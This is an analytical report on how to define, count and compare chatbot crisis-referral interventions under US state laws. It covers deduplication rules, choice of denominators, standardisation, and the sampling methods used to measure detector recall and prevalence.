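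| Notices to users | 200 | The other 800 users have no contact who accepted an invitation |
| Completed reviews | 190 | Ten cases are still waiting when the month ends |
| Cases in which reviewers decide to alert the contact | 50 | Reviewers do not share the detector's concern in 140 cases |
| Messages sent | 100 | Each contact gets an email and a text |
| Contacts known to have opened a message | 35 | Some ignore it, and others read it without leaving a trace |

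The automated flags are easy to log and useful for checking the detector, but a flag alone does nothing for the user, so it shouldn't count as an activation. Completed reviews measure the staff's workload and how often reviewers agreed with the detector (50 of 190 cases, or 26%), and that rate is worth publishing. But a review that ends without an alert is a decision not to intervene, so it shouldn't count either.

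The remaining options are to count an alert when the company sends it or when the contact receives it. Receipt matters more to the person in danger, but a company often can't establish it. A phone network may confirm that a text reached a phone without showing that anyone read it. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* explains that a contact doesn't need a ChatGPT account, so OpenAI may have no app activity to check. It is better to count alerts when they are sent, and to publish the share with confirmed delivery and the typical delay next to the count. An email and a text about the same case should count as one alert. Otherwise the case could be counted twice when the user has supplied both an email address and a phone number for the contact, as OpenAI recommends.

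The same rule works for banners. A company's server tells the app to show a banner, and the app occasionally fails to show it. Every company should have a record of the instruction, but not every app reports what appeared on the screen.

Reviews can also put a flag and its alert in different reporting years. If the detector flags a trusted-contact case at 11:40 p.m. on December 31, OpenAI could meet its one-hour target and still send the alert at 12:20 a.m. on January 1. A company that counts the alerts it sends should date each one by when it was sent.

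California's AB 1988, the bill on pausing conversations after a second crisis message, would require records of more than one stage. Operators would have to document every credible crisis expression they detect, the duration and conditions of each pause, and any action they take in response, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). With all three records, a reader could see at which stage cases stop progressing. The bill had reached the Senate by May 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026).

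### Which forms qualify

A fixed banner is the easiest kind of crisis referral to count, because software triggers it and can log each display. But Anthropic notes that Claude may also give crisis resources in its own replies. If only banners counted, a company whose model reliably gave the hotline number in its answers instead of showing a banner would report zero referrals, even though its users received the same information.

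Model-written referrals should therefore count. A company can find them by searching replies for the phone numbers and links on a fixed list of crisis services. This will occasionally pick up a reply to someone who only asked what 988, the US suicide and crisis line, is. A reviewer could remove such replies, but two companies would probably judge them differently, so their counts will be easier to compare if both leave them in.

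A help link that stays on the screen after an intervention should count as one activation, because the intervention was triggered only once. According to Google's *An update on our mental health work*, when the company's chatbot, Gemini, recognises a potential suicide or self-harm crisis, it shows an interface through which the user can chat with, call or text a hotline, or visit its website, and this option remains available for the rest of the conversation. If the user sends 30 more messages, the company should still count one referral rather than 31. A help link that every user sees all the time should count as zero, since nothing in the conversation triggered it.

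Gemini also has a "Help is available" module for conversations that suggest the user needs information about mental health. That user may not be close to a crisis, so Google should report this module's activations separately from those of its crisis response, even if both contain a hotline number.

A refusal without a referral is a safety intervention, but it doesn't direct anyone to help, so it belongs on a separate line from referrals. A message that contains both a refusal and a referral should count once on each line, and nobody should add the two lines together.

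Anthropic's crisis resources include a digital safety plan, a short personal plan that users write for moments when they have thoughts of suicide. The plan may well help, but a message that offered only the plan would not refer the user to a crisis service.

Oregon is stricter than California about the form of a referral. The referral must include contact information and a hyperlink for 988, or for an accredited peer-support line if the operator identifies the user as under 25 (Oregon Legislature). A phone number without a link may therefore count in California but not in Oregon.

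### Which unit and deduplication window to use

The simplest method is to count every user message that leads to a referral, because the company doesn't need to record who the user is or define a conversation. But the total then depends heavily on when the product displays its banner. A product that repeats the banner after every despairing message will report far more referrals than one that waits two hours before repeating it, as Claude does, even if both help the same people.

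Counting each conversation once removes most of that difference, but it requires a definition of a conversation. A user might return to the same chat after three days, or open three chats in one evening. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes a similar gap in California's rule on break reminders for minors, which applies to "continuing" interactions without specifying how long a pause must be to end one. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes research into how the model should respond when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. Counting by conversation would include that person twice.

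A *user-day* is one user on one calendar day, however many referrals they see. Repeated banners and multiple chats don't inflate the count, but it depends on the time zone. If a company uses Coordinated Universal Time, the day changes at 4 or 5 p.m. in California, so a Californian who sees banners at 3 p.m. and 6 p.m. counts twice.

A *user-year* count includes each person at most once a year. It comes closest to showing how many people the product referred to a crisis service, which is probably the number journalists will want most. But the company would have to record which users had seen a crisis referral and keep that record for up to a year. People with two accounts would count twice. The monthly figures also would not add up to the annual one, because someone who saw a banner in January and another in June would count in both months but only once in the year.

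A 24-hour deduplication window avoids the time-zone problem. The window opens when a user sees a referral, and any further referrals in the next 24 hours don't count. The rule must specify whether those later referrals extend the window. Suppose someone sees a referral every 20 hours for 30 days, for a total of 36. If the window always closes after 24 hours, every second referral opens a new one, and the count is 18. If each referral extends the window by another 24 hours, it never closes during the month, and the count is 1. A month of repeated crises would then be counted the same as a single evening's crisis, so later referrals should not extend the window.

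AB 1988's 72-hour rule for pauses is similarly unclear about when the 72 hours start. Suppose a user writes crisis messages at hours 0, 48 and 96. The second message triggers a pause. The third triggers another pause if the 72 hours run from the second message, but only a warning if they run from the first.

### Which users and products to include

California's law doesn't make clear whether operators should count referrals outside the state. Oregon's law is more naturally read as requiring an Oregon-only total, because the annual count covers referrals made under a duty that concerns "users in this state". A company that records the state or country from which each user connects can produce either a state-only total or an overall one.

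The count should include every language the product supports. If a detector works only in English, conversations in Spanish will add nothing to the total, and a reader might assume those users needed no intervention. The list of crisis services also has to cover every country where the product is available. A company that searched only for 988 would miss referrals to hotlines abroad.

Reports should list minors separately, partly because they can receive different interventions, such as parental alerts. OpenAI stops those alerts when it identifies a teenager with a linked account as 18 or older. Reports should therefore classify each referral by the teenager's age at the time.

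When people use a chatbot without logging in, the company can't reliably tell whether two referrals went to the same person. Leaving these users out would hide real referrals. The company can instead count each logged-out conversation as a separate user and report those counts on their own line, so they don't distort the figures for people with accounts.

Counts can also differ because of business accounts. Trusted-contact alerts are not available in ChatGPT's shared workspaces for businesses and schools. Washington's law defines a user as someone who interacts with the chatbot for personal use, which Gluck says may exclude workplace uses. A company that included business customers in its Washington total might report referrals that the law doesn't require.

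Many chatbots run on a model that another company built. A small companion app can be an operator under California's law even if it bought its model from a large AI company. Bass, Berry & Sims, a US law firm, therefore advises such businesses to revisit their contracts so that they can monitor and report interactions. The app should count the referrals its users see, and the model's developer should leave them out of its own total so that they aren't counted twice when someone adds up the published figures.

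An app that uses Claude may also have to build its own referral system, because Anthropic describes its banner as a feature of Claude.ai, the company's own service. The app might get hotline numbers in the model's replies without getting the banner or a log of when it appears.

### One user under eight counting rules

Suppose a user has a 40-message conversation with a chatbot. The detector flags 12 of the messages, and the user sees banners at 6 p.m., 8:30 p.m. and 11 p.m. Reviewers read the conversation and send one alert to the user's trusted contact. At 3 p.m. the next day, the user starts a new conversation, the detector flags one message, and a fourth banner appears.

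| Counting rule | Total |
|---|---|
| Flagged messages | 13 |
| Banners and alerts together | 5 |
| Banners | 4 |
| Conversations with at least one banner | 2 |
| User-days with at least one banner | 2 |
| Banners after applying a 24-hour window | 1 |
| Users with at least one banner in the year | 1 |
| Alerts to trusted contacts | 1 |

The highest total is 13 times the lowest, for the same person over the same two days. The range could easily be wider. If the model had also written a hotline number in six replies without a banner, there would be 10 crisis referrals instead of 4.

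Product changes also affect these counts differently. If the company showed at most one banner per conversation, the number of banners would fall from 4 to 2, but the user-day total would still be 2 and the 24-hour total would still be 1. This is a strong reason to use a deduplication window in any figure meant for comparing companies or years, since a change in how often a banner repeats has little effect on a deduplicated count.

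### What California's wording leaves open

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to report the "number of times the operator has issued a crisis service provider referral notification". The answer can't be the table's total of 13, because that counts flags rather than notifications. It can't be 5 either, because an alert to a trusted contact doesn't refer the user to a crisis service. The annual count of users is also hard to defend, because it counts a person who receives referrals in January and June only once.

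The phrase is less clear about whether a "notification" can be a model-written reply or must be a separate notice such as a banner. Section 22602 describes the crisis notification only by its function, referring the user to crisis services, and a sentence in a reply can do that. It requires the notice that the chatbot is not human to be "clear and conspicuous", but it doesn't repeat those words for the crisis referral. An operator that relies on its model's replies to meet the duty to refer should certainly count them, because it can't treat the same sentence as a notification for one section and not for the next.

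"Issued" could mean that the server sent the banner or that the banner appeared. The law uses "issue" for the notice about not being human and "providing" for the crisis notification, apparently with no difference in meaning, so the wording gives little help in choosing between the two readings.

It is also unclear whether repeats count. An operator could argue that the 8:30 and 11 p.m. banners only repeated its 6 p.m. notification, which would make the total 2, but counting all four seems closer to the text. Adding the six model-written referrals would make it 10. Three operators could therefore reasonably report 2, 4 and 10 for the same user.

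Washington asks for notifications "issued to users", so alerts to parents and trusted contacts don't belong in the count. It also allows "human-mediated" referrals, so a staff member's message directing the user to a hotline could qualify.

Bass, Berry & Sims advises operators to adopt a standardised definition of "referral" and keep an audit trail. This will make each company's figures consistent from year to year. But if every company writes its own definition, readers still won't be able to compare figures between companies.

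### A model definition

The definition below produces two figures. *Referrals issued* follows the wording of the California law as closely as a mechanical rule can. *Referral episodes* applies a deduplication window and is better for comparing companies. California's filing has no place to report the second figure, so a company would have to publish it on its own website.

1. A crisis referral is a banner, link or passage of text that a product sends to a user in response to a conversation, and that gives a phone number, text number or link for at least one crisis service on a published list. It counts whether the company wrote the text in advance, the model generated it or a member of staff sent it.
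2. Links that all users see regardless of what they write do not count. Refusals, safety plans and break reminders count only if they contain a crisis referral. Alerts to parents, trusted contacts or the police go on separate lines, with one alert per case regardless of how many channels carry it.
3. A referral counts when the company's server sends it, and belongs to the calendar year of that moment in the time zone of the state receiving the report. Anything published for all countries uses Coordinated Universal Time.
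4. Everything the product sends in response to one user message counts as one referral. A link that remains on the screen counts once per conversation, when it first appears.
5. *Referrals issued* is the number of referrals under rules 1 to 4, with no further deduplication.
6. *Referral episodes* is the number of 24-hour windows. A window opens with a user's first referral, or with the first referral after an earlier window has closed. Later referrals do not extend it, and it belongs to the year in which it opens.
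7. Each account is one user. For people who are not logged in, each conversation is one user, and their totals appear on a separate line.
8. Both figures cover all languages and are broken down by the state or country from which the user connected. Minors and business accounts have separate lines, based on the account's status when the server sent the referral.
9. The company that offers the product to the user counts the referral, even if another company supplied the model.

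Under this definition, the user in the example adds 4 to referrals issued and 1 to referral episodes. If the model also wrote the hotline number in those six other replies, each answering a different message within the same 24 hours, the user adds 10 to referrals issued and still adds 1 to referral episodes.

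## Choosing a denominator

Comparing activation counts across products requires dividing each count by the amount of use. Use can be measured in people, conversations, messages or hours, and the choice can determine which product looks worse. Similarly, the choice between flights and hours determined which aircraft fleets looked worse.

### Five ways to measure use

| Denominator | Question the rate answers | How a company could distort it |
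|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | How likely is a user to see an intervention in a given week? | Count duplicate, automated or barely used accounts |
| Conversations | How likely is a conversation to lead to an intervention? | Start a new conversation after every short pause |
| Messages | How often does the product intervene per message? | Count the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages |
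| Hours of use | How often does the product intervene per hour? | Count time when the app is open but idle |
| Conversations on the sensitive subject | When the subject comes up, how often does the product intervene? | Add conversations that barely touch on it, or leave out those with only indirect hints |

A share of weekly users is the easiest rate to understand, and OpenAI used one for its 2025 estimates. But someone who types one question counts as much as someone who chats all night. A company that put its chatbot in a search box could gain millions of weekly users who never hold a conversation, and its activation rate would fall. Fake accounts also add to the total. Meta (2026) estimates that they made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people in late 2025. Removing a similar share from a chatbot's user count would raise a rate of 0.10% only to about 0.105%.

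Dividing by messages adjusts for how much people write, but it favours products that keep them talking. If a chatbot ends every reply with a question, users will probably send more messages, and the rate will fall even if the same people see the same banners. Dividing by hours works well for voice calls, which have a clear start and end, but for text, somebody has to decide whether to count time when the chat is open and the user is away.

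Conversations on the sensitive subject are the most relevant denominator for judging a crisis referral, but the company has to find them first. If it uses the same detector that triggers the referral, the rate will be close to 100% no matter how many people the detector misses. Human reviewers would need to identify these conversations in a random sample instead. A high rate looks good for crisis referrals, so a company might also leave out ambiguous cases in which its product did nothing.

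A denominator can also grow because a company redefines its unit. From August 24, 2026, YouTube counts a view from a video's first frame, even if the video starts automatically on the home page. YouTube (2026) now calls the old measure an "engaged view". NewscastStudio's *YouTube changes how views are counted across all video formats* (2026) reports that the company expects public view counts to rise faster as a result. If a video service divided its warnings by its views, a change like this would immediately lower the warning rate, even if people saw just as many warnings. Publishing the rate under both definitions for a few months would show the effect of the change.

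### How the ranking can reverse

In this invented example, product X might be a general assistant and product Y a companion app. The figures cover one week, and no user sees more than one intervention.

| | Product X | Product Y |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 10 million | 1 million |
| Messages per user | 20 | 400 |
| Total messages | 200 million | 400 million |
| Activations | 10,000 | 4,000 |
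| Share of users with an activation | 0.10% | 0.40% |
| Activations per million messages | 50 | 10 |

A user of Y is four times as likely to see an intervention during the week, even though a message sent to Y is only one fifth as likely to trigger one, because Y's users send 20 times as many messages.

X's owner would prefer to publish the rate per user, and Y's owner would prefer the rate per message. Each should publish both rates and the average number of messages per user. Readers can then use any two of the figures to check the third, because the rate per message multiplied by the average number of messages per user equals the rate per user. For X, 50 per million messages times 20 messages per user is 1,000 per million users, or 0.10%.

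Counting by conversation can rank Y above or below X, depending on where Y's software divides the same messages. Suppose X's users each divide their 20 messages among five conversations, which gives 200 activations per million conversations. If Y's users each have four very long conversations, Y's rate is 1,000 per million. If Y's app starts new conversations more readily and each user has 40, the rate is 100 per million.

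### Weekly and yearly figures

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts this at 1.2 million people a week, based on about 800 million weekly users.

The yearly number of people is much harder to estimate. If the same 1.2 million people showed these signs every week, the yearly number would also be 1.2 million. If each week brought entirely different people, it would be 52 times as high, or 62.4 million. Both extremes are implausible, but the weekly share alone isn't enough to work out where between them the yearly number falls. If the average person in the group appeared in four weeks of the year, it would be 15.6 million.

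A company that reports the share of users who trigger a safety intervention each month will usually look worse than one that reports the weekly share, even if their users are identical, because a longer period gives each person more chances to trigger one.

The numerator and denominator have to cover the same period. This is easy to get wrong because the state laws require annual counts, while companies often publish weekly users. If an operator reports 100,000 referrals for the year and has one million weekly users, dividing the first number by the second gives 10%, which looks like one user in ten. But the average week had about 1,900 referrals, or 0.19 per 100 weekly users.

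### How shares of users and messages get mixed up

heise online's *ChatGPT*, an English translation of a German article, turns OpenAI's 0.15% of users into 0.15% of "weekly conversations" and its 0.05% of messages into 0.05% of "chats". It then multiplies 0.15% by 800 million users and arrives at 1.2 million conversations about suicide and self-harm.

The 1.2 million is the number of people who had at least one such conversation. Some probably had several, so the number of conversations should be higher. The article also says that the 0.05% showed concrete suicidal intentions, but that figure includes implicit signs as well.

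Once "messages" has become "chats", readers can easily mistake the 0.05% for a percentage of people too. Multiplying it by 800 million users gives 400,000, but that is not a count of users or messages, because the percentage refers to messages. If users send an average of 20 messages a week, they send 16 billion in total, and 0.05% of that is 8 million messages. Those could come from 8 million people who wrote one each or from 80,000 people who wrote 100 each. Companies could prevent some of this confusion by publishing the number of people next to every percentage of users, and the number of messages next to every percentage of messages.

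### Adjusting for different users

Two products can have different activation rates simply because different people use them. *Direct standardisation* shows what each product's rate would be if both had the same mix of users. An analyst divides each product's users into groups and calculates the rate in each group. The analyst then multiplies each rate by the group's share of a chosen *standard population* and adds up the results.

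The figures below are invented. Rates are the number of users with an activation per 10,000 weekly users.

| | Companion app: share of users | Companion app: rate | Assistant: share of users | Assistant: rate | Standard population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 60% | 40 | 10% | 50 | 20% |
| Adults | 40% | 10 | 90% | 12 | 80% |
| Overall rate | | 28 | | 15.8 | |
| Standardised rate | | 16 | | 19.6 | |

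The companion app's overall rate is almost twice the assistant's, but its rate is lower among both teenagers and adults. Its overall rate is higher only because most of its users are teenagers, who trigger more interventions on both products. With the standard mix, its rate is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16, compared with 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 12 = 19.6 for the assistant.

The same method can adjust for country and type of use, with groups such as "adults in Canada who mainly want help with work". But three age groups, ten countries and four types of use make 120 groups. In the smallest ones, a single activation could greatly change the rate or identify a person, so broad groups are usually better.

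Adjusting for type of use is also more questionable than adjusting for age or country, because the product itself influences how people use it. If a companion app encourages people to confide in it, adjusting for the share of emotional conversations would remove part of the effect that a regulator wants to see. A company that makes this adjustment should publish the rate with and without it.

In the table, the companion app does better in both groups, so any standard population would put it ahead. If it did better with teenagers and worse with adults, the ranking would depend on the population chosen. Someone other than the companies should therefore choose the population, and the rates for each group should appear next to the standardised rate. Standardisation also doesn't correct for one detector being more sensitive than another.

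### Confidence intervals for sampled rates

A count taken from complete logs has no sampling error, because nobody drew a sample. A rate that depends on people reading conversations does. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and find 20 in which the user is at risk, an estimate of 0.20%. If *p* is that share and *n* is the number of conversations, the usual 95% confidence interval is:

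*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This gives a range of about 0.11% to 0.29%. If the company found 0.25% in a sample of the same size the following year, the rise could easily be due to chance. To halve the range, reviewers would have to read 40,000 conversations, because precision improves with the square root of the sample size.

If the reviewers find no cases, the company shouldn't report that the true rate is zero. A common rule of thumb puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate at three divided by the sample size, which here is 0.03%.

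The formula assumes that every item in the sample is independent. A sample of 10,000 messages from only 500 users contains much less information than 10,000 independent messages would, since one person in crisis may have written dozens of them. The company should sample users first or use a method that widens the interval to account for messages from the same user. The interval also doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes. If they consistently misread sarcasm as despair, a larger sample will narrow the interval without correcting the error.

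### Meta's prevalence

Social media companies first published how much content they removed and how much of it their software found before a user complained. When Facebook began reporting on hate speech, its software found 23.6% of the hate speech the company removed, and by 2021 it found over 97%. But a company that removed only one hateful post would score 100% if its software had found that post. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that this measure doesn't show what the company is missing, and called prevalence its most important metric.

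Meta defines "prevalence" more narrowly than AI companies do, as the estimated share of content views that showed something against its rules. It therefore measures what people saw despite the safeguards. OpenAI's prevalence estimates describe users' situations, whether or not ChatGPT responded well. If the rules and methods stay the same, a lower prevalence at Meta is an improvement, which is not necessarily true of a lower activation rate.

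The measure is based on views because a post that nobody opens does not harm readers. Facebook (2019) compared the method to testing air for pollutants and explained that a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than one seen once.

Meta says reviewers label each sampled view as violating or not. For some violations, Meta samples more heavily where it expects to find them, for example in Groups rather than the main feed, which makes the estimate more precise. It publishes 95% ranges, but only an upper limit for very rare violations. An upper limit of 0.04% means Meta estimates at most 4 violating views in every 10,000.

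| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: violent and graphic content | 0.15–0.16% (Q4 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (Q2 2026) |
| Instagram: violent and graphic content | 0.09–0.10% (Q4 2025) | 0.14–0.15% (Q2 2026) |
| Facebook: adult nudity and sexual activity | 0.10–0.11% (Q4 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (Q2 2026) |
| YouTube: all violations except spam | 0.63–0.72% (Q4 2017) | 0.08–0.09% (Q4 2024) |

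The Facebook and Instagram figures come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta attributes the rise in violent content to real-world events and describes it as 0.05% on both services, which is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the share of views grew by about a third on Facebook and about half on Instagram.

Changes in method can also look like changes in content. In late 2025, the figure for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) explains that it only "appeared to increase" because better training and new procedures had changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta also said that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence, so some of the changes in the table may come from the new tools.

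### YouTube's violative view rate

In 2018, YouTube began publishing the number of videos it removed. In 2021 it added the *violative view rate*, an estimate of the percentage of views that go to videos that break its rules (YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*).

*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how YouTube samples views. Software gives each video a risk score. YouTube then divides views into four groups by score, with a fifth for videos that have no score yet, and human reviewers check a random sample from each group. In Barnett's example of a day with 4,000 sampled views, the lowest-risk group makes up 80% of all views but about half of the sample, while the highest-risk group makes up 1% of views and 6% of the sample. YouTube then averages the five groups' violation rates, weighting each by the group's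 actual share of views. This is the same arithmetic as standardisation, with YouTube's own views as the standard population.

A single day's estimate is still rough. With a true rate of 0.20%, Barnett's example has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, so the day's figure could easily be 0.10% or 0.30%. Averaging 91 such days divides the error by about 9.5, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.01 percentage points. This matches the margins YouTube reported for its quarterly figures.

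Barnett, a statistician at MIT, endorsed the method wholeheartedly, but Google commissioned and paid for his assessment, and he did not have YouTube's underlying data or evaluate the quality of its reviewers. His conclusion gives the rate as about 0.01%, although his table puts it at 0.18% for early 2021. He may have picked up the margin of error by mistake. Even a statistics professor can misstate a small percentage by a factor of 18, so companies should probably write such rates as "18 in every 10,000 views".

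Part of the long decline in YouTube's rate is hard to interpret. In Google's *Transparency Report*, the rate falls from 0.19–0.21% in the second quarter of 2021 to 0.09–0.11% in the third. Google's log of changes to its reporting, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, has no 2021 entry that would explain the drop. The log does explain a slight increase in 2025, when YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling. Videos that had been acceptable became violations, so the rate could rise without any change in what people watched.

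A chatbot company could adapt this kind of sampling to conversations. The most detailed description is *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), which covers a system that Pinterest runs every day. If software makes a risky post ten times as likely to enter the sample, the post counts for one tenth as much in the estimate. A poor risk score therefore widens the range around the estimate but doesn't push the estimate up or down. The same sample also gives separate rates by country and by part of the app, which an analyst needs for standardisation. Outsiders can copy the method, but they can't judge the results because Pinterest keeps its actual levels for sensitive policies confidential.

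### What critics say these rates hide

A low percentage can still represent a large total. When YouTube introduced its rate, it declined to disclose how many times people had watched the offending videos, saying that a percentage puts the problem in context, according to the NZ Herald. It does, but a total would also have added context. The Desk (2025) reported that YouTube deleted over 1.3 million videos in 2024 after each had passed 1,000 views. Together, those videos had more than 1.3 billion views. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* reported researchers' objection that prevalence can mask the true amount of violating content.

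Prevalence is an average over views, so it also doesn't show how the harm is distributed among viewers. If 20 of every 10,000 views show violent content, 20 people may have seen one post each, or one person may have seen all 20. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* distinguishes views from viewers for popular posts. Someone who sees the same post every morning for a week counts as seven views but one viewer.

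Meta's measure is also limited in coverage. It includes the parts of Facebook and Instagram that produce more than 90% of views but leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. A chatbot company couldn't exclude private conversations, because they make up nearly all of its product. Some subjects are also hard to measure this way. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it could not provide prevalence figures for misinformation, although it does for bullying.

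The most serious criticism is that these rates measure violations of the company's rules, while users care about what happened to them. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023) describes an Instagram survey in which 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. Bejar, who led safety engineering at Facebook until 2015 and later consulted for Instagram, accuses Meta of responding to such findings by talking about prevalence. A legal complaint on behalf of 33 states made a similar accusation. Meta reported hate speech in only 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views, while its own surveys allegedly showed that users encountered harmful content far more often (Social Media Today).

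Different denominators can explain a large part of this gap. Suppose each teenager sees 5,000 posts and messages in a week, and 13% of them receive one unwanted advance. Then 26 in every million views are unwanted advances. A company could truthfully publish that figure even though about one teenager in eight receives an unwanted advance every week.

The rest of the gap comes from bad experiences that the rules don't cover. Bejar testified that well over 90% of the problems users reported in his first period at Facebook did not technically violate its policies. In half of the cases that teenagers rated as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to outsiders. Reviewers who label sampled posts would miss most of these problems, however many posts they read.

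Surveys have errors too. Instagram's researchers first put the figure for unwanted advances at 24.4%, then revised it to 13%. But surveys also reach people who never complain. According to Bejar, 51% of Instagram users had a negative experience in a given week, only 1% of them reported the content, and 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. Among a million users, that is 510,000 people with a bad experience, 5,100 reports and about 100 removals.

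Bejar wants companies to publish the percentage of teenagers who experience unwanted advances each quarter. He also found that the best way to measure a support tool was to ask users, "Did you get help with what you needed?" A chatbot company that surveys its users could ask the same question and include people who never saw a banner.

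## Measuring missed cases and false alarms

Even with a well-chosen denominator, an activation rate doesn't reveal the detector's errors. To measure them, a company has to check individual cases.

### Two products with the same count

Take a product with *N* users in a given week that counts each user it flags as one activation. If *p* is prevalence, *N* × *p* users are at risk, and a detector with recall *r* flags *N* × *p* × *r* of them. The other *N* × (1 − *p*) users are not at risk, and the detector wrongly flags a share *f* of them, where *f* is its false-positive rate. Adding the two groups gives the expected count:

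activations = *N* × [*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

The two hypothetical products below each have one million weekly users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at risk. This rate matches OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 0.20% | 0.26% |
| Users at risk, flagged | 1,200 | 600 |
| Users at risk, missed | 300 | 900 |
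| Other users flagged | 1,997 | 2,596 |
| Activations | 3,197 | 3,196 |
| Precision | 38% | 19% |

Product A reaches twice as many people at risk as product B, but their counts differ by only one because product B wrongly flags six more of every 10,000 harmless users.

The activation count and the number of users aren't enough to work out a product's prevalence, recall and false-positive rate, because they give only one equation for three unknowns. Learning one of the three still leaves the other two undetermined. For example, a third product with product A's false-positive rate, half its recall and twice its prevalence would report 3,194 activations but would miss 1,800 people at risk, compared with 300 for product A.

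Changes over time are a little easier to interpret. If a company keeps the same detector and its errors stay constant, a rising activation rate means that prevalence has risen. But false alarms make the rise look smaller than it is. If product A's prevalence rose from 0.15% to 0.20%, the number of people at risk would grow by a third, while activations would grow by only about 12%, to 3,596.

### Working back to prevalence

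A company that knows its detector's recall and false-positive rate can rearrange the formula to estimate prevalence. With *a* as the activation rate, the count divided by *N*:

*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to account for errors in screening tests. For product A, it gives (0.3197% − 0.20%) / (80% − 0.20%) = 0.15%, the correct rate.

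The result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. The next table keeps product A's activation rate and recall fixed and changes only the company's estimate of *f*.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated prevalence | Estimated users at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0.275% | 2,750 |
| 0.15% | 0.213% | 2,125 |
| 0.20% (correct) | 0.150% | 1,500 |
| 0.25% | 0.087% | 874 |
| 0.30% | 0.025% | 247 |
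| 0.35% | Below zero | Impossible |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in *f* changes the prevalence estimate by about 40%. An error in recall has a much smaller effect. If the company believed recall was 70% instead of 80%, it would estimate a prevalence of 0.17%.

This makes the formula risky when the false-positive rate comes from a laboratory test. If a detector wrongly flags 2 of 1,000 harmless test messages, its estimated rate is 0.2%, but one more or one fewer false alarm would have changed that to 0.3% or 0.1%. Real users also write messages unlike any in the test.

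Measuring precision on the product's own flags is safer. Multiplying product A's 3,197 activations by its precision gives 1,200 true cases, and dividing those by its recall of 80% gives the 1,500 people at risk. Small errors affect this result less because the calculation doesn't subtract one small percentage from another.

### Checking flagged and unflagged users

Precision is the easier of the two to measure. If experts review a random sample of 1,000 of product A's flagged users and find that about 38% are at risk, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points. The same review gives the false-positive rate to within about 0.01 percentage points, because the company knows how many users it flagged and very few of its users are at risk.

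Recall is much harder to estimate, because the missed cases are among the 996,803 users whom product A did not flag. Only 300 of those users are at risk, about three in every 10,000. If experts read the conversations of 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged users and find three missed cases, the total number missed could plausibly be from about 60 to 870, so recall could be between 58% and 95%.

The same exercise at product B would probably find about nine missed cases, which is consistent with a recall of 26% to 59%. The ranges for the two products still overlap slightly, even though one detector is twice as good as the other and each company has read 10,000 people's private chats.

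A company can do better by sampling according to the detector's score, as YouTube does for videos. Most detectors give each conversation a score and flag those above a threshold, so missed cases should be most common just below it. In this illustration, 240 of product A's 300 missed users are among the 20,000 with the highest scores below the threshold.

| Unflagged users | Number | At risk | Reviewed | Expected finds | Users each reviewed person represents |
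|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 240 | 2,000 | 24 | 10 |
| All others | 976,803 | 60 | 8,000 | 0.5 | 122 |

The company multiplies the number of cases found in each group by the number in the last column and adds the results. The typical error in the estimated number of missed cases falls from about 170 to about 100. A simple random sample would need roughly 30,000 users to match that.

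The low-scoring group remains a problem because reviewers will often find no missed cases there, and a single missed case adds 122 people to the estimate. But if a company skips this group, it will never learn about the people its detector fails to recognise at all, such as those who write in a dialect or hint at suicide through a story.

Testers can use test accounts to send messages they know should trigger an intervention and see whether it appears. They can also check whether an alert reaches a parent's phone. But they can't know how closely their messages resemble those of actual users.

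For interventions that involve staff, recall has to cover the whole process. If an automated system catches 80% of the teenagers at risk and reviewers approve an alert for 90% of those, parents hear about 72%. A company that published only the first figure would overstate how well its alerts work.

### When reviewers disagree

In its footnote on precision and recall, OpenAI describes the true cases as conversations that "really are unsafe". Someone has to decide which conversations are unsafe, and qualified people may disagree.

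OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when rating ChatGPT's replies, but they might agree more or less often on whether a user is at risk. Some of their agreement would also have been by chance. Two people who each called half of the replies undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time.

Disagreement between reviewers can greatly change a detector's measured precision. Suppose two clinicians review 100 flagged users. They agree that 30 are at risk and 45 are safe, but disagree about the other 25, so they agree 75% of the time. Precision is 30% if both have to consider a user at risk, but 55% if one is enough. The same choice arises in defibrillator studies when specialists disagree about a shock.

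Reviewers' mistakes distort estimates of recall even more. If the people checking product A's unflagged users wrongly judge one in 1,000 harmless users to be at risk, they will add about 1,000 false missed cases to the 300 real ones. Product A's recall would then appear to be 48% instead of 80%. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent missed case without knowing what the first one decided.

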